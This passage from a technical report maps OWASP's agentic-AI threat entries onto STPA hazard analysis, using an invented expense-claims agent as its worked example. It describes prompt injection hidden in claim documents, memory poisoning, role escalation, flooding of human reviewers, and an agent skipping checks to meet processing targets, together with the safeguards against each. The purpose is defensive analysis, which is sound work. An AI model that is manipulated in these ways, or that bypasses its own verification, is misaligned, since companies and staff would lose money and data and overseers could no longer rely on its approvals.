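The point about unknown threats is stronger, but it depends on the control still working when someone attacks it. An attacker who learns about the telephone check may flood the employees with urgent requests until they stop calling, which is T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop. They might also change the supplier's telephone number in the company's records beforehand. Unlike accidents, attacks can be designed to get around a safeguard, so the owner still needs a list of known attacks to try against the control.

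### The argument for starting from threats

The most serious objection to starting from losses is that an attacker may want something that nobody thought to list. In one of OWASP's scenarios under T9, Identity Spoofing & Impersonation, the attacker acts under another user's identity to incriminate that user.

Suppose a company has listed three losses for its expense-claims agent: stolen money, leaked customer data and interrupted service. An employee with a grudge gets into a colleague's account and submits a series of claims so obviously fraudulent that the agent is certain to reject them. It does, and correctly logs each one under the colleague's name. None of the three losses has occurred, but the colleague is dismissed for fraud. A hazard analysis based on those losses would give analysts no reason to examine this case, because every command the agent gave was right with respect to them.

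A defender of STPA can reply that the method was never limited to the owner's losses, and that the employees who use the agent are stakeholders too. That is correct, but somebody still has to think of the loss. A team that asks managers what could go wrong with expense claims will probably hear about fraud and delays. Wrongful accusation is less likely to come up, because it is hard to imagine without also imagining someone who wants it to happen. Anyone who reads the T9 scenario gets the idea immediately. (Whether the company should then add the loss to its list is a separate decision.)

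Defenders also need something concrete to test. "The system pays claims that are not valid" defines a failure but doesn't give testers an input to try. OWASP's scenario of an expense claim with hidden instructions does, and the people who configure filters, permissions and alarms need the same kind of detail. Yu et al. favour starting from the system, but they accept that starting from threats is well structured and efficient against known attacks. They object that it works less well for new kinds of system with little experience behind them. AI agents are new, but the attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected already amount to a good deal of experience, and defenders who ignored it would have to rediscover much of it.

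Loss-first analyses also have difficulty setting priorities. If each loss scenario inherits the rank of the loss it leads to, two scenarios that lead to the same loss rank equally, even if one needs a skilled attacker with inside access and the other needs a single email. Yu et al. count the lack of a way to evaluate scenarios as a limitation of STPA-based methods, including their own. Threat models can help because they describe the system from the attacker's side, where the difference in effort is obvious.

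### What the critics of STPA-Sec found

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner published an early critique of STPA-Sec in 2016, after applying it to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system. As Yu et al. summarise it, the critique is that STPA-Sec gives analysts too little guidance on deliberate causes, leaves out data exchanges that are not directly connected to controlling a process, and does not cover properties such as confidentiality.

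The first criticism is fair. To write a useful attack scenario, the analyst has to know what the attacker wants, what they can do and which parts of the system they can reach. STPA's usual prompts come from accidents and don't cover any of this. Schmittner and his co-authors suggested extra prompts, including tampered feedback and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. A threat catalogue can serve the same purpose in more detail.

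The criticism about confidentiality is weaker. Yu et al. agree with it, but their results are evidence against it. They analysed a system that lets drivers unlock a car with a smartphone, once with STPA-Sec and once with their own variant, STPA-DFSec. Both analyses started from the same losses and system weaknesses, one of which was a leak of sensitive information. With STPA-Sec, they found that the account name and password could leak while the phone registers successfully with the server, and that someone might intercept and decrypt the data in transit. STPA-Sec can therefore deal with confidentiality if the analyst lists disclosure at the start, as the 2018 handbook allows.

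The criticism about data exchanges is the most important of the three for AI agents. Suppose a company sends a copy of its agent's logs to an outside analytics firm every night. The transfer gives the agent no commands or feedback, so a hazard analyst drawing control loops may leave it out. If the logs contain customer records, a thief could steal them from the firm without accessing the agent.

STPA-DFSec addresses this by replacing the control structure with a diagram of functions and the data that flows between them. In the car-key example, this gave more detail on some causes. Where STPA-Sec had one scenario in which an attacker modifies the phone's software, STPA-DFSec had three: the software skips the encryption, uses a forged key or runs an altered algorithm. But one data-flow scenario could also correspond to several in STPA-Sec, because registering, logging in and locking the door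 all use the same channels. Yu et al. conclude that their variant shows where in the data processing a problem occurs, while STPA-Sec shows which use of the system it affects. They tested their own variant on a toy example, and the results are better evidence of how finely each method divides problems than of which method misses fewer.

### Studies that combine STPA with threat models

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, provide the most direct test of the order of work. After analysing a three-metre model of an autonomous ship with STPA and then STPA-Sec, they added five threat-modelling techniques in turn to see what each would contribute.

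| Technique added to STPA-Sec | Further threats or vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse a function) | 2 |
| Attack tree (a diagram of the ways to reach an attacker's goal) | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Model of social and technical dependencies | 0 |

Most of the five threats that the data flow diagram revealed concerned missing encryption between parts of the boat. This supports the criticism that control loops can hide data exchanges.

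Torkildson and colleagues analysed the boat again, this time doing the security analysis before searching for unsafe control actions. They identified further communications that needed encryption, such as those between the remote controller and the boat's computer, and noted that an attack on any of them might lead to an unsafe control action. They concluded that doing the security analysis first reveals more safety risks, and they recommend threat modelling both before and after STPA.

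This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the team was analysing the same boat for a second time and some of the improvement may come from familiarity. "Security first" is also slightly misleading, since the team had identified the unacceptable losses in the earlier study and began the new threat modelling only after they had a control structure. The experiment therefore supports looking for threats before deciding which commands are unsafe, but it doesn't show that an analyst should do so before listing losses.

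Other researchers add a threat model inside STPA. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines the safety and security versions of STPA into one method for systems that join software to physical processes, such as power grids. According to Yu et al., it adds explicit security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. This mapping is useful for a crosswalk because it lets analysts link component-level threats to the control structure. An analyst can record that the "memory" in the control structure is a particular database, then look up attacks on that database without naming it in a hazard.

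STRIDE is a common choice for this kind of combination. Its six categories (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege) are a much shorter set of prompts than OWASP's catalogue. In *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios*, de Souza, César and colleagues (2020) used STRIDE to find deliberate causes in the last step of STPA, which is where they belong according to the loss-first argument. They tried the combination on one example and reported a more complete analysis. Sahay and colleagues reached a similar view in their ship study, and suggest feeding the threats that STRIDE identifies into STPA-Sec to give it more structure. In *Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE*, Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata took their security requirements for a drone delivery system from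 an STPA analysis extended with STRIDE. They then looked for places where those requirements conflicted with or reinforced the safety and business requirements, and found the workflow feasible.

These are all small case studies, mostly by the people who proposed the method, and none of them concerns an AI agent. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much a threat list adds. But they all found that STPA benefits from a threat list, and the STRIDE studies got that benefit without turning threats into hazards.

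### A precedent in car security

Carmakers already list harmful outcomes separately from attacks and link the two. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes a process called threat analysis and risk assessment. The analyst first defines the item, including its boundary, function and surroundings, and identifies the assets that need protection. The analyst then records *damage scenarios*, which describe harmful consequences, separately from *threat scenarios*, which describe potential actions that could bring about one or more damage scenarios. For example, headlights going out on a dark road would be part of a damage scenario, and a forged message that switches them off would be part of a threat scenario.

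The standard also has analysts rate the severity of the damage scenario separately from the difficulty of each attack path, two judgements that people easily confuse. If somebody discovers an easier way to forge the message, only the difficulty rating has to change. A crosswalk for AI agents could handle priorities the same way, recording severity on the hazard side and the attacker's effort on the threat side. This would fill the gap that Yu et al. noticed in STPA.

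The standard does not prescribe a method for finding either kind of scenario, so engineers can use STPA for part of the work. A method for vehicle software in *Technical Report* (2022) derives damage scenarios from safety hazards, following an earlier approach by engineers at Bosch, and takes the assets to protect from the loss scenarios that STPA produces. Engineers then identify the security property each function needs and the type of threat that would violate it. The work concentrates on spoofing and tampering that could corrupt safety-critical data. That limit is sensible for a safety project, but the analysis would be unlikely to include a leak of the driver's location history, since no safety hazard leads to it. Keeping the two kinds of scenario separate does not prevent omissions if one list is the only source for the other.

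### Losses first, then threats, then losses again

The loss-first side is right about where most threat entries belong, and the threat-first side is right that a list of losses written without attackers in mind will have gaps. An analyst can accept both points by using the threat catalogue twice, first to find causes and then to check the list of losses:

1. List the losses with the stakeholders and derive the hazards from them.
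2. Draw the control structure, and add any data flows that carry neither commands nor feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Write loss scenarios, using the threat entries as prompts for deliberate causes, and look for accidental causes of the same actions.
5. Go back to the threat scenarios that fit the system but found no place in step 4. For each one, work out who would be harmed and whether that harm is on the list of losses. If it isn't, ask the stakeholders whether it should be.

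The data flows in step 2 address the best-supported criticism of STPA-Sec. An analyst who follows Torkildson and colleagues can also start threat modelling at that step, because the losses are already recorded.

Keeping the catalogue closed during step 1 is probably better, though no study has tested this. An analyst who has just read 17 threat entries may be tempted to write one hazard for each. But knowing about attacks does no harm if the analyst describes the outcome and leaves out the method. One system weakness in the car-key study is that unauthorised people can control the doors without the rightful users noticing. Yu et al. point out that this describes a spoofing attack without using the word "spoofing".

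Step 5 takes some time, but it fits the method, because Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise the list of hazards as they go. It can also lead analysts to causes that don't involve an attacker. Suppose the company with the expense-claims agent decides that wrongful accusation is a loss. The new hazard is that the system attributes an action to someone who did not take it. An unsafe control action is that the agent files a claim under an employee's name when that employee did not submit it. The stolen account from T9 is one cause. The analyst could then find others, such as two employees sharing a login or the agent confusing two people with the same surname. Neither would fit T9, because neither involves an attacker, but the company would probably not have looked for them if it had not noticed the loss through the T9 scenario.

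## Building the mapping table: an expense-claims agent worked through

Official guidance already recommends using both a threat catalogue and a hazard analysis. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends OWASP's work for threat modelling. It also recommends STPA and STPA-Sec for analysing the system as a whole, but doesn't explain how to connect the results.

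OWASP applies nine of its 17 entries to an agent that handles employees' expense claims: T1, T2, T3, T6, T7, T8, T10, T12 and T13. It gives a risk and an example attack for each entry but doesn't list what the company could lose. The losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and mapping table below are therefore invented for illustration, as are the details of how the agent works. A real company would get different ones from its own stakeholders.

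### How the agent works

Suppose an employee submits a claim with receipts attached. The agent reads the documents, compares them with the company's expenses policy, and approves or rejects the claim. It must refer any claim above €500 to a reviewer in the finance department. The payment system pays whatever the agent or the reviewer has approved, and the company has promised to pay valid claims within 20 working days. The agent keeps earlier claims in memory, which helps it detect unusual ones. It can also send emails, for instance to ask for a missing receipt.

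The system boundary includes the agent with its memory and tools, the reviewer and the payment system. People who submit claims and people who receive emails are outside it.

Referrals are hard to place in the control structure because they travel upwards, from the agent to the reviewer who supervises it, which would normally make them feedback. But the agent decides whether to refer a claim, and a wrong decision can cause harm, so referrals count as control actions here. According to Leveson and Thomas, confusing control actions with feedback rarely changes the results much. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will still ask, when writing loss scenarios, what happens if it is missing or late.

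### Losses and hazards

The company wants to avoid paying money it doesn't owe, customers and staff want their data kept private, and staff want to be reimbursed on time. These concerns become three losses, each with one hazard.

| Hazard | Loss it leads to | What has to be true outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The system pays a claim that breaks policy | L-1: Money paid without entitlement | The claimant never had the expense |
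| H-2: Records reach unauthorised recipients | L-2: Private data disclosed | The recipient opens the records |
| H-3: A valid claim stays unpaid past its deadline | L-3: Staff not repaid on time | Nothing further |

H-1 can occur without L-1, although the two sound alike. An employee who took a taxi to a client and lost the receipt may submit a claim that breaks policy, even though the company owes them the money. Paying that claim is a hazard but not a loss. The same payment to someone who never took a taxi is a loss. The company can't observe the taxi ride and can only control which claims it pays.

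H-3 is almost the same as L-3. Leveson and Thomas give similar examples, such as a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission, which they trace to "loss of mission". The company could make the hazard more useful by setting an internal deadline a few days before the promised date, so that somebody has time to act before staff lose out.

Most of the aircraft hazards in the handbook trace to several losses. The expense-claims hazards trace to one each only because the list of losses is so short. If the company added regulatory fines as a loss, H-2 would probably trace to that too.

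Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that the system must not pay a claim that breaks policy. Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that apply after a hazard has occurred, such as requiring the company to detect such a payment and try to recover the money. Neither constraint specifies a solution, because choosing one this early could keep the team from noticing a better one.

### Unsafe control actions

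Leveson and Thomas divide the description of an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context, and the hazard it leads to. The table combines the error type and the command.

| ID | Controller | What the controller does | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Agent | Approves a claim | The evidence fails policy | H-1 |
| U2 | Agent | Does not refer a claim to a reviewer | The claim is high-value | H-1 |
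| U3 | Agent | Sends an email containing records | The agent has not checked the recipient | H-2 |
| U4 | Reviewer | Approves a claim too early | The reviewer has not yet examined it | H-1 |
| U5 | Agent or reviewer | Decides a claim too late | The claim is valid | H-3 |

Three of STPA's four forms appear here. The fourth doesn't apply because approving a claim or sending an email has no meaningful duration.

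The context column must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes or why. "The agent approves a claim because someone has poisoned its memory" would be a poor version of U1 because it excludes every other reason for the same approval. "The agent approves a claim, resulting in fraud" would be no better, because it gives the outcome instead of the circumstances that made the approval wrong.

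U3 is deliberately strict. An email to an unchecked recipient may reach someone entitled to read it, but STPA is based on the worst case, in which the recipient is a stranger. U2 is strict in the same way, because an unreferred claim for €5,000 may be valid. If the agent neither refers nor approves a valid claim, the claim waits, and U5 covers that delay.

An unsafe command stays on the list even if an existing safeguard might catch it. An accountant may catch some wrong payments at the end of the month, but U1 stays because the accountant could miss one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) likewise looks only for ways in which a command could be unsafe at this stage, and leaves causes and existing mitigations for later. It typically found several unsafe versions of each command, as happens here with approvals, which appear in U1, U4 and U5.

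### From a flood of requests to two losses

T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, is the best entry to follow through every step because it leads to two hazards. In OWASP's example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent escalate thousands of low-priority approval requests. The tired reviewers then approve high-impact fraudulent transactions without checking them properly.

The **cause** is the attacker's injected instruction, which could be hidden in a document attached to a claim. The **component** is the review queue. The **agent action** is referring claims that need no review. The existing five unsafe control actions are enough here because the damage depends on what the reviewer does next, though this action could be listed as a sixth. The **context** is that the company has no extra reviewers and its payment deadline still applies.

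Some invented figures show why the same flood of requests can have two results. Suppose the only reviewer needs eight minutes to examine a claim properly, and so can handle 60 in an eight-hour day. The attack adds 3,000 requests to the queue. A colleague then submits a valid claim for €600, which goes to the back of the queue.

| Time spent on each request | Requests decided per day | Wait for the valid claim |
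|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 60 | 50 working days |
| 5 minutes | 96 | About 31 working days |
| 3.2 minutes | 150 | 20 working days |

If the reviewer keeps examining every request properly, the colleague's claim misses its deadline by 30 working days. This is U5, which leads to H-3 and L-3. To meet the deadline, the reviewer would have to decide each request in 3.2 minutes, less than half the time a proper examination takes. They would then approve claims before they finish examining them, which is U4 and leads to H-1 and L-1. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request may cause both, since the valid claim is still late and a fraudulent one is more likely to be approved.

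T10 therefore needs two rows in the mapping table. OWASP's example mentions only the careless approvals, and its general description of T10 also focuses on rushed decisions and reduced scrutiny. An analyst who copied the example into a table would probably have missed the late repayments. STPA reveals them by requiring the analyst to ask what happens if each command comes too late.

Recording the cause simply as "too many requests" would also be a mistake. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors because this hides how they combine. For example, the flood harms nobody if the company can call in 20 more reviewers for a week. Writing out the whole scenario also makes it easier to think of versions with no attacker, such as a rush of genuine claims at the end of the financial year or a manager lowering the referral limit from €500 to €50.

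The two rows matter when the company chooses safeguards. For overloaded reviewers, OWASP suggests, among other things:

- ranking the review queue by risk
- automating low-risk approvals
- limiting the number of requests
- balancing the work among reviewers

All four seem to help against fraud, but reviewing the riskiest claims first may leave the honest €600 claim waiting until the flood ends. With a limit on requests, staff are repaid late if the claims over the limit have to wait, and some fraudulent claims may get through if the agent approves them itself. Only balancing the work has no obvious drawback for either hazard, but it needs more than one reviewer.

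As a more basic measure, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a case needs human approval. If a fixed rule refers only claims above €500, hidden text can't make the agent escalate thousands of small ones. An attacker could still submit thousands of claims for €501, but the company could limit how many claims each employee may submit in a day.

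### The other five linked entries

In **T1 (Memory Poisoning)**, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered versions of a fraudulent claim. The agent flags them at first, but it learns from them and gradually starts treating the pattern as normal. It then approves a claim whose evidence fails policy (U1), which leads to H-1.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish between a controller with a false belief and one whose decision-making has become inadequate over time. T1 can involve either. If the attacker has planted a single false statement, such as "receipts are optional for taxis", the company can delete it. A shift built up over hundreds of claims is harder to undo because no single record caused it. OWASP recommends keeping snapshots of the memory, which would let the company restore an earlier state. Managers who regularly approve claims without receipts could accidentally teach the agent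 to do the same.

**T2, Tool Misuse.** This is the malformed invoice from the first example of an event in both lists. The agent emails customer records without checking the recipient (U3), so the row leads to H-2 and L-2. Tracing the path also shows that the agent can read customer records, which it may not need for processing expense claims. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires. Removing this access would prevent the attack whatever the invoice contained. H-2 would stay on the list, though, because the agent would still handle employees' receipts and bank details.

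**T3, Privilege Compromise.** An attacker sends a request that exploits a weak role check and switches the agent from a restricted role to an administrator's. If the restricted role can approve claims only up to €500 and the administrator's role has no limit, the agent can now approve a high-value claim without referring it (U2), which leads to H-1.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted identity. The agent has too much access from the start, so an alarm for role changes would never go off. An analyst who included this version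 would give it its own row because it needs a different countermeasure.

**T6, Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation.** Hidden text in a claim document convinces the agent that speed matters more than security, so it approves high-value claims without verification. This is U2, because the claims never reach a reviewer. It is also U1 if the claims' evidence fails policy, but both lead to H-1, so recording U1 too would not link T6 to another hazard.

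**T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors.** The agent again puts speed first, this time because of the company's own claim-processing targets. It skips checks and approves claims whose evidence fails policy (U1), which leads to H-1. This could happen without an attacker, if an employee attached the wrong receipt on a busy day. T6 and T7 need separate rows because they call for different countermeasures, even though the agent behaves in much the same way in both.

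### The finished table

| Entry | Scenario | Unsafe action | Hazard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Repeated fraudulent claims teach the agent to accept the pattern | U1 | H-1 | L-1 |
| T2 | A malformed invoice makes the agent email customer records to an attacker | U3 | H-2 | L-2 |
| T3 | A crafted request gives the agent a role with no approval limit | U2 | H-1 | L-1 |
| T6 | Hidden text persuades the agent to approve high-value claims without verification | U2 | H-1 | L-1 |
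| T7 | The agent skips checks to meet its processing targets | U1 | H-1 | L-1 |
| T8 | | | | |
| T10 | A flood of requests leads a reviewer to approve claims without examining them | U4 | H-1 | L-1 |
| T10 | A flood of requests keeps valid claims waiting past their deadline | U5 | H-3 | L-3 |
| T12 | | | | |
| T13 | | | | |

Nine entries and three hazards make 27 possible pairs, and the table links seven of them. Repudiation & Untraceability (T8), Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) and Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems (T13) are unmapped, so their rows are blank.

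Some rows in a larger crosswalk would have no unsafe action to list in the table, because the system may fail to carry out a correct command. For example, a reviewer might correctly reject a claim, and an attacker with administrator access might change the record to "approved" before the payment system reads it. Neither the agent nor the reviewer has given an unsafe command, but the company still pays the claim. The analyst could write "rejection not carried out" in the unsafe-action column, which is untidy but better than leaving the case out.

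### Reading the table in both directions

A security engineer usually starts from a threat entry. If someone reports a new way to overwhelm reviewers, the engineer looks up T10 and finds that it has a one-to-many link to H-1 and H-3. The finance department needs to know because of the possible fraud, and whoever handles staff complaints needs to know because of the delays.

A finance director is more likely to start from a loss. Sorting the same rows by hazard gives a shorter table:

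| Hazard | Unsafe actions | Linked entries |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The system pays a claim that breaks policy | U1, U2, U4 | T1, T3, T6, T7, T10 |
| H-2: Records reach unauthorised recipients | U3 | T2 |
| H-3: A valid claim stays unpaid past its deadline | U5 | T10 |

Five entries lead to H-1, so the link is many-to-one. Someone investigating a wrongly paid claim can treat these entries as a list of deliberate causes to check, and use the unsafe action to narrow it. If a reviewer approved the claim without examining it, T10 is the obvious place to start. If no reviewer saw a €5,000 claim, T3 and T6 are better candidates. The investigator should also consider accidents, which have no T-number.

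Testers can use the same list before anything goes wrong, by trying each of the five scenarios under H-1 as an attack on any control that is supposed to prevent wrong payments. However, a hazard with five linked entries isn't necessarily more likely to occur than a hazard with one.

### One requirement for five entries

The company could turn the constraint for H-1 into a requirement on its payment system:

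*Pay a claim only if its evidence meets the policy and, for claims above €500, a reviewer has examined and approved it.*

This requirement applies to all five entries linked to H-1 and to an employee's honest mistake, which no threat entry covers. A memory safeguard, such as scanning new records for anomalies or noting where each one came from, applies only to T1 in this table. If the company can afford only one of the two this year, the requirement looks like the better choice.

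The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the memory safeguard is something engineers can install, while the requirement only states what must be true. One way to enforce the requirement would be a payment gate, a separate program that checks every approved claim before the payment system releases any money. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that the agent be unable to override its constraints and that a central service check authorisation at every request, and a payment gate would need both features. A check that runs only at start-up lets an attacker exploit an old "allow" decision long after it should have lapsed. Builders can also use OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide to access controls and protection while an agent is running.

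### Whether the gate can replace the other safeguards

A well-built gate makes some of the safeguards for individual entries unnecessary, but not all of them. It works best against T6. Hidden text may cause the agent to treat a €5,000 claim as urgent, but instructions in claim documents don't affect the gate, which blocks the payment because no reviewer has approved it. This protection works even if the company's filter for hidden instructions misses the text.

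The gate is less reliable when it has to judge evidence, which matters most for T1 and T7. An ordinary program can check that a receipt is attached, that the amounts match and that nobody has claimed for the same receipt before. It can't easily tell whether a dinner was a business expense, and such questions are presumably one reason for using an agent. If the gate relies on the agent's answer, a poisoned memory or a badly chosen target can still lead to a wrong payment.

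A second agent could check the first one's answer, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests using one to validate new tasks against policy. This should help against T1 if the second agent has a separate memory. It would help less against T6, because both agents may read the same hidden text and be misled by it.

T3 threatens the gate itself. An attacker with administrator access might raise the referral limit to €50,000 or add a reviewer's approval to the record. The gate would then pay the claim while following its rules exactly. The company therefore needs some of the safeguards that OWASP lists for T3, including granular permissions and audits of privileged operations. No role the agent can obtain should have permission to change the gate's rules or records.

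With T10, the weak point is the reviewer. The gate can check that a reviewer clicked "approve", but not that they examined the claim first. Requiring the claim to stay open for at least five minutes wouldn't guarantee an examination, because a tired reviewer can open it and walk away. Only a manageable workload makes a real examination likely, so the company can't treat the safeguards against T10 as optional.

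Even where the gate works, the others are worth keeping. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a single security mechanism. The gate checks only payments, so an agent hijacked by hidden text could still email private records after the gate has blocked a fraudulent claim. False records in the agent's memory would also remain, and the attacker could keep trying until the gate let something through.

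The gate can also make H-3 worse, because the reviewer has to look at the claims it blocks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain, which would add to the reviewer's queue. An attacker could submit hundreds of claims designed to fail the gate's checks, and honest employees would wait behind them. A gate that blocked every payment would meet the requirement against H-1, but no employee would be repaid. The company therefore needs a second requirement that limits how long a valid claim can wait, and it should test the gate against both requirements before deciding how strict to make it.

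## What a link asserts and how to check it

In the finished table for the expense-claims agent, Overwhelming Human in the Loop (T10) has links to two hazards, but the links assert different things. A flood of requests is enough to delay valid claims (H-3). It can lead the system to pay a claim that breaks policy (H-1) only if someone also submits such a claim, and even then it just makes a tired reviewer more likely to approve it. If the company stops the flood, the delays end, but a rested reviewer will still occasionally approve a bad claim. A reader can work this out only by knowing what each link asserts.

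### Four claims behind the same mark

An analyst who links a threat entry to a hazard could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What the analyst has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The threat can cause the hazard | A sequence of events that leads from one to the other | T2 and H-2: a malformed invoice makes the agent email customer records to a stranger |
| The threat makes the hazard likelier | The hazard can happen anyway, but happens more often under the threat | T10 and H-1: a flood of requests makes careless approvals more common |
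| The threat hides or prolongs the hazard | Something else causes the hazard, and the threat delays its discovery or repair | T8 and H-1: thin logs keep the finance department from noticing wrong payments |
| The two share a subject | Both descriptions concern the same topic | T3 and H-2: both are about who may do what |

To tell these claims apart, the analyst can remove the threat from the scenario and leave everything else unchanged. Without the malformed invoice, the agent sends no email, so T2 is a cause. Without the flood, the reviewer catches more of the bad claims but not all of them. With better logs, the wrong payment still goes out, but somebody notices sooner. Late detection can cost more than the payment itself. A €400 error that the company corrects within a week costs €400, but the same error repeated every week for a year costs €20,800.

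The link between T3 and H-2 fails the test because there is no scenario from which to remove the threat. In the T3 row, the attacker gets the agent a role with no approval limit, but no records are sent anywhere. If the administrator's role can also read every employee's receipts, the analyst can write that scenario and claim T3 as a cause of H-2. Until then, the shared subject is only a reason to look further.

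One plausible scenario is enough to support the claim that a threat can cause a hazard. A blank cell means only that the analyst didn't find such a scenario. The claim that a threat makes a hazard more likely needs a comparison, and few companies have the data for one. Writing down the reason for expecting an increase is more honest than inventing a percentage.

### Why set relations suit requirements better than causes

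Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that many published mappings show that two items are related but not how, so users have to read both documents to find out what a link means. Their report for the US standards agency NIST, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), sets out a method for describing links between documents, with four styles of mapping.

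| Style | What a link means | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | The two items are related in some way | Pointing readers to more information |
| Supportive | One item helps to achieve the other | Linking a product's functions to security goals |
| Set theory | The items share all, some or none of their content | Comparing two versions of a standard |
| Structural | One item is part of the other | Recording a document's headings and subheadings |

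A "concept crosswalk" in this sense is the barest kind of crosswalk, a list of pairs with no further description.

The set theory style has five relations. An item can be a subset of another, a superset of it, equal to it, partly overlapping with it ("intersects with") or unrelated to it. The analyst also has to say whether the comparison is based on the items' wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks with almost the same requirement about managing identities, except that one applies it to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two requirements only overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning, provided that the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

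Set relations work well for requirements because if requirement B includes everything in requirement A, a company that meets B has also met A. This inference doesn't apply to a cause and its effect. False data in the agent's memory can cause a wrong payment, but it isn't part of the payment, and preventing one does not necessarily prevent the other.

Set relations are still a poor fit if an analyst compares occasions instead of content. The days on which the memory contains false data and the days on which the system makes a wrong payment are both sets, and they may overlap. But they would overlap even if the two coincided by chance, and the overlap has no direction. Nearly every cell in the table would read "intersects with", and Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style for cases where that relation is rare.

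The supportive style comes closer because it has a direction. It also distinguishes an item that is one way of achieving another from an item that is necessary for the other. For example, memory poisoning (T1) is one of several ways to reach H-1. But the style describes how items help achieve something desirable, and it can't express that a threat hides a hazard. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has no way to map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, and they allow custom styles where the existing ones don't fit. The four claims in the table above amount to such a style. Scarfone and colleagues also warn that each additional type of relation makes the work slower and the distinctions finer, which is a good reason to stop at four.

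Other parts of their advice carry over unchanged. Before starting, the analyst should write down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it connects, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. Each link should have a written reason. They also recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of tenuous ones is of little use. In a hazard analysis, this rule should be applied to directness rather than likelihood, because STPA assumes the worst case and a rare attack can lead straight to a serious loss. An unlikely cause therefore still deserves a row, but a shared subject is not enough to justify one.

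### False links from joined tables

Links that are correct on their own can produce false links when software combines them. Suppose the company starts letting the agent email payment instructions to the payroll office. To avoid adding a row, an analyst widens U3 from "sends an email containing records" to "sends an email without checking it". U3 now leads to H-2 if the email carries records, and to H-1 if it carries an instruction to pay a claim that breaks policy.

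The analyst keeps two short tables, one linking threat entries to unsafe actions and one linking unsafe actions to hazards. T2 is linked to U3 because of the malformed invoice. T6 is now linked to U3 as well, because hidden text in a claim could make the agent send a payment instruction. Joining the two tables on U3 gives four rows:

| Joined row | Scenario behind it |
|---|---|
| T2, U3, H-2 | A malformed invoice makes the agent email customer records |
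| T2, U3, H-1 | None |
| T6, U3, H-1 | Hidden text makes the agent email a payment instruction |
| T6, U3, H-2 | None |

Half of the rows are unfounded, although every link in the two original tables is correct. The email in the T2 scenario carries only records, so it can't cause a payment. The join loses the condition that determines which hazard follows. The problem gets worse as the tables grow. If five entries lead to an action and the action can lead to three hazards, the join produces 15 rows, even if the analyst has written only five scenarios.

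The remedy is to give each scenario its own identifier and use that as the key.

| Scenario | Entry | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sc-1: malformed invoice, customer records | T2 | U3 | H-2 |
| Sc-2: hidden text, payment instruction | T6 | U3 | H-1 |

Software that joins on the scenario can't combine the invoice from Sc-1 with the payment instruction from Sc-2. Splitting U3 into two unsafe actions would also work here and would fit STPA's emphasis on context. But some actions lead to several hazards in the same context, so the scenario is the safer key.

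An unfounded row may still be true. Someone might design an invoice that makes the agent email a payment instruction, and then T2 would lead to H-1. The joined table is a reasonable source of ideas for new scenarios, as long as nobody counts its rows as findings.

### Link counts and coverage percentages

H-1 has five linked entries and H-2 has one, but that doesn't make H-1 five times as risky. The count depends partly on how OWASP divided its catalogue. If OWASP merged T6 and T7, H-1 would have four linked entries without any change to the agent. The count also leaves out how often each attack succeeds and how much it costs. The one attack linked to H-2 could be an email that anyone can send and that exposes every customer, while the five linked to H-1 could each require an insider and cost €500.

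AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for the risks of AI agents, allows a rough comparison of link counts with expert opinion. Version 0.8 sorts the risks into ten categories and maps each entry in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications to one primary and two secondary categories, which makes 30 links. It also reports a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked the ten categories by severity. Access control violations had the most links, five, and ranked first. Unsafe interaction with critical systems ranked close behind with only three links, all secondary. Supply chain risk had a single link, so a ranking by link count would have put it last, but the contributors ranked it above cascading failures and untraceability, which had two each. This is a weak test, because the survey records opinions and the average scores were close together.

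Percentages also depend on the list used as the denominator. The risk categories of *SingGuard-NSFA* cover 8 of the 10 items in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (a list for software built on language models), 6 of the 10 in the Top 10 for agents, and 8 of the 17 entries in the threat catalogue. The same guardrail taxonomy therefore has a coverage of 80%, 60% or 47%. All three figures are correct, but none is the share of attacks that the guardrail stops. A company choosing a guardrail could easily see only the highest figure. The threat catalogue gives the lowest partly because more of its entries are threats that a filter cannot address.

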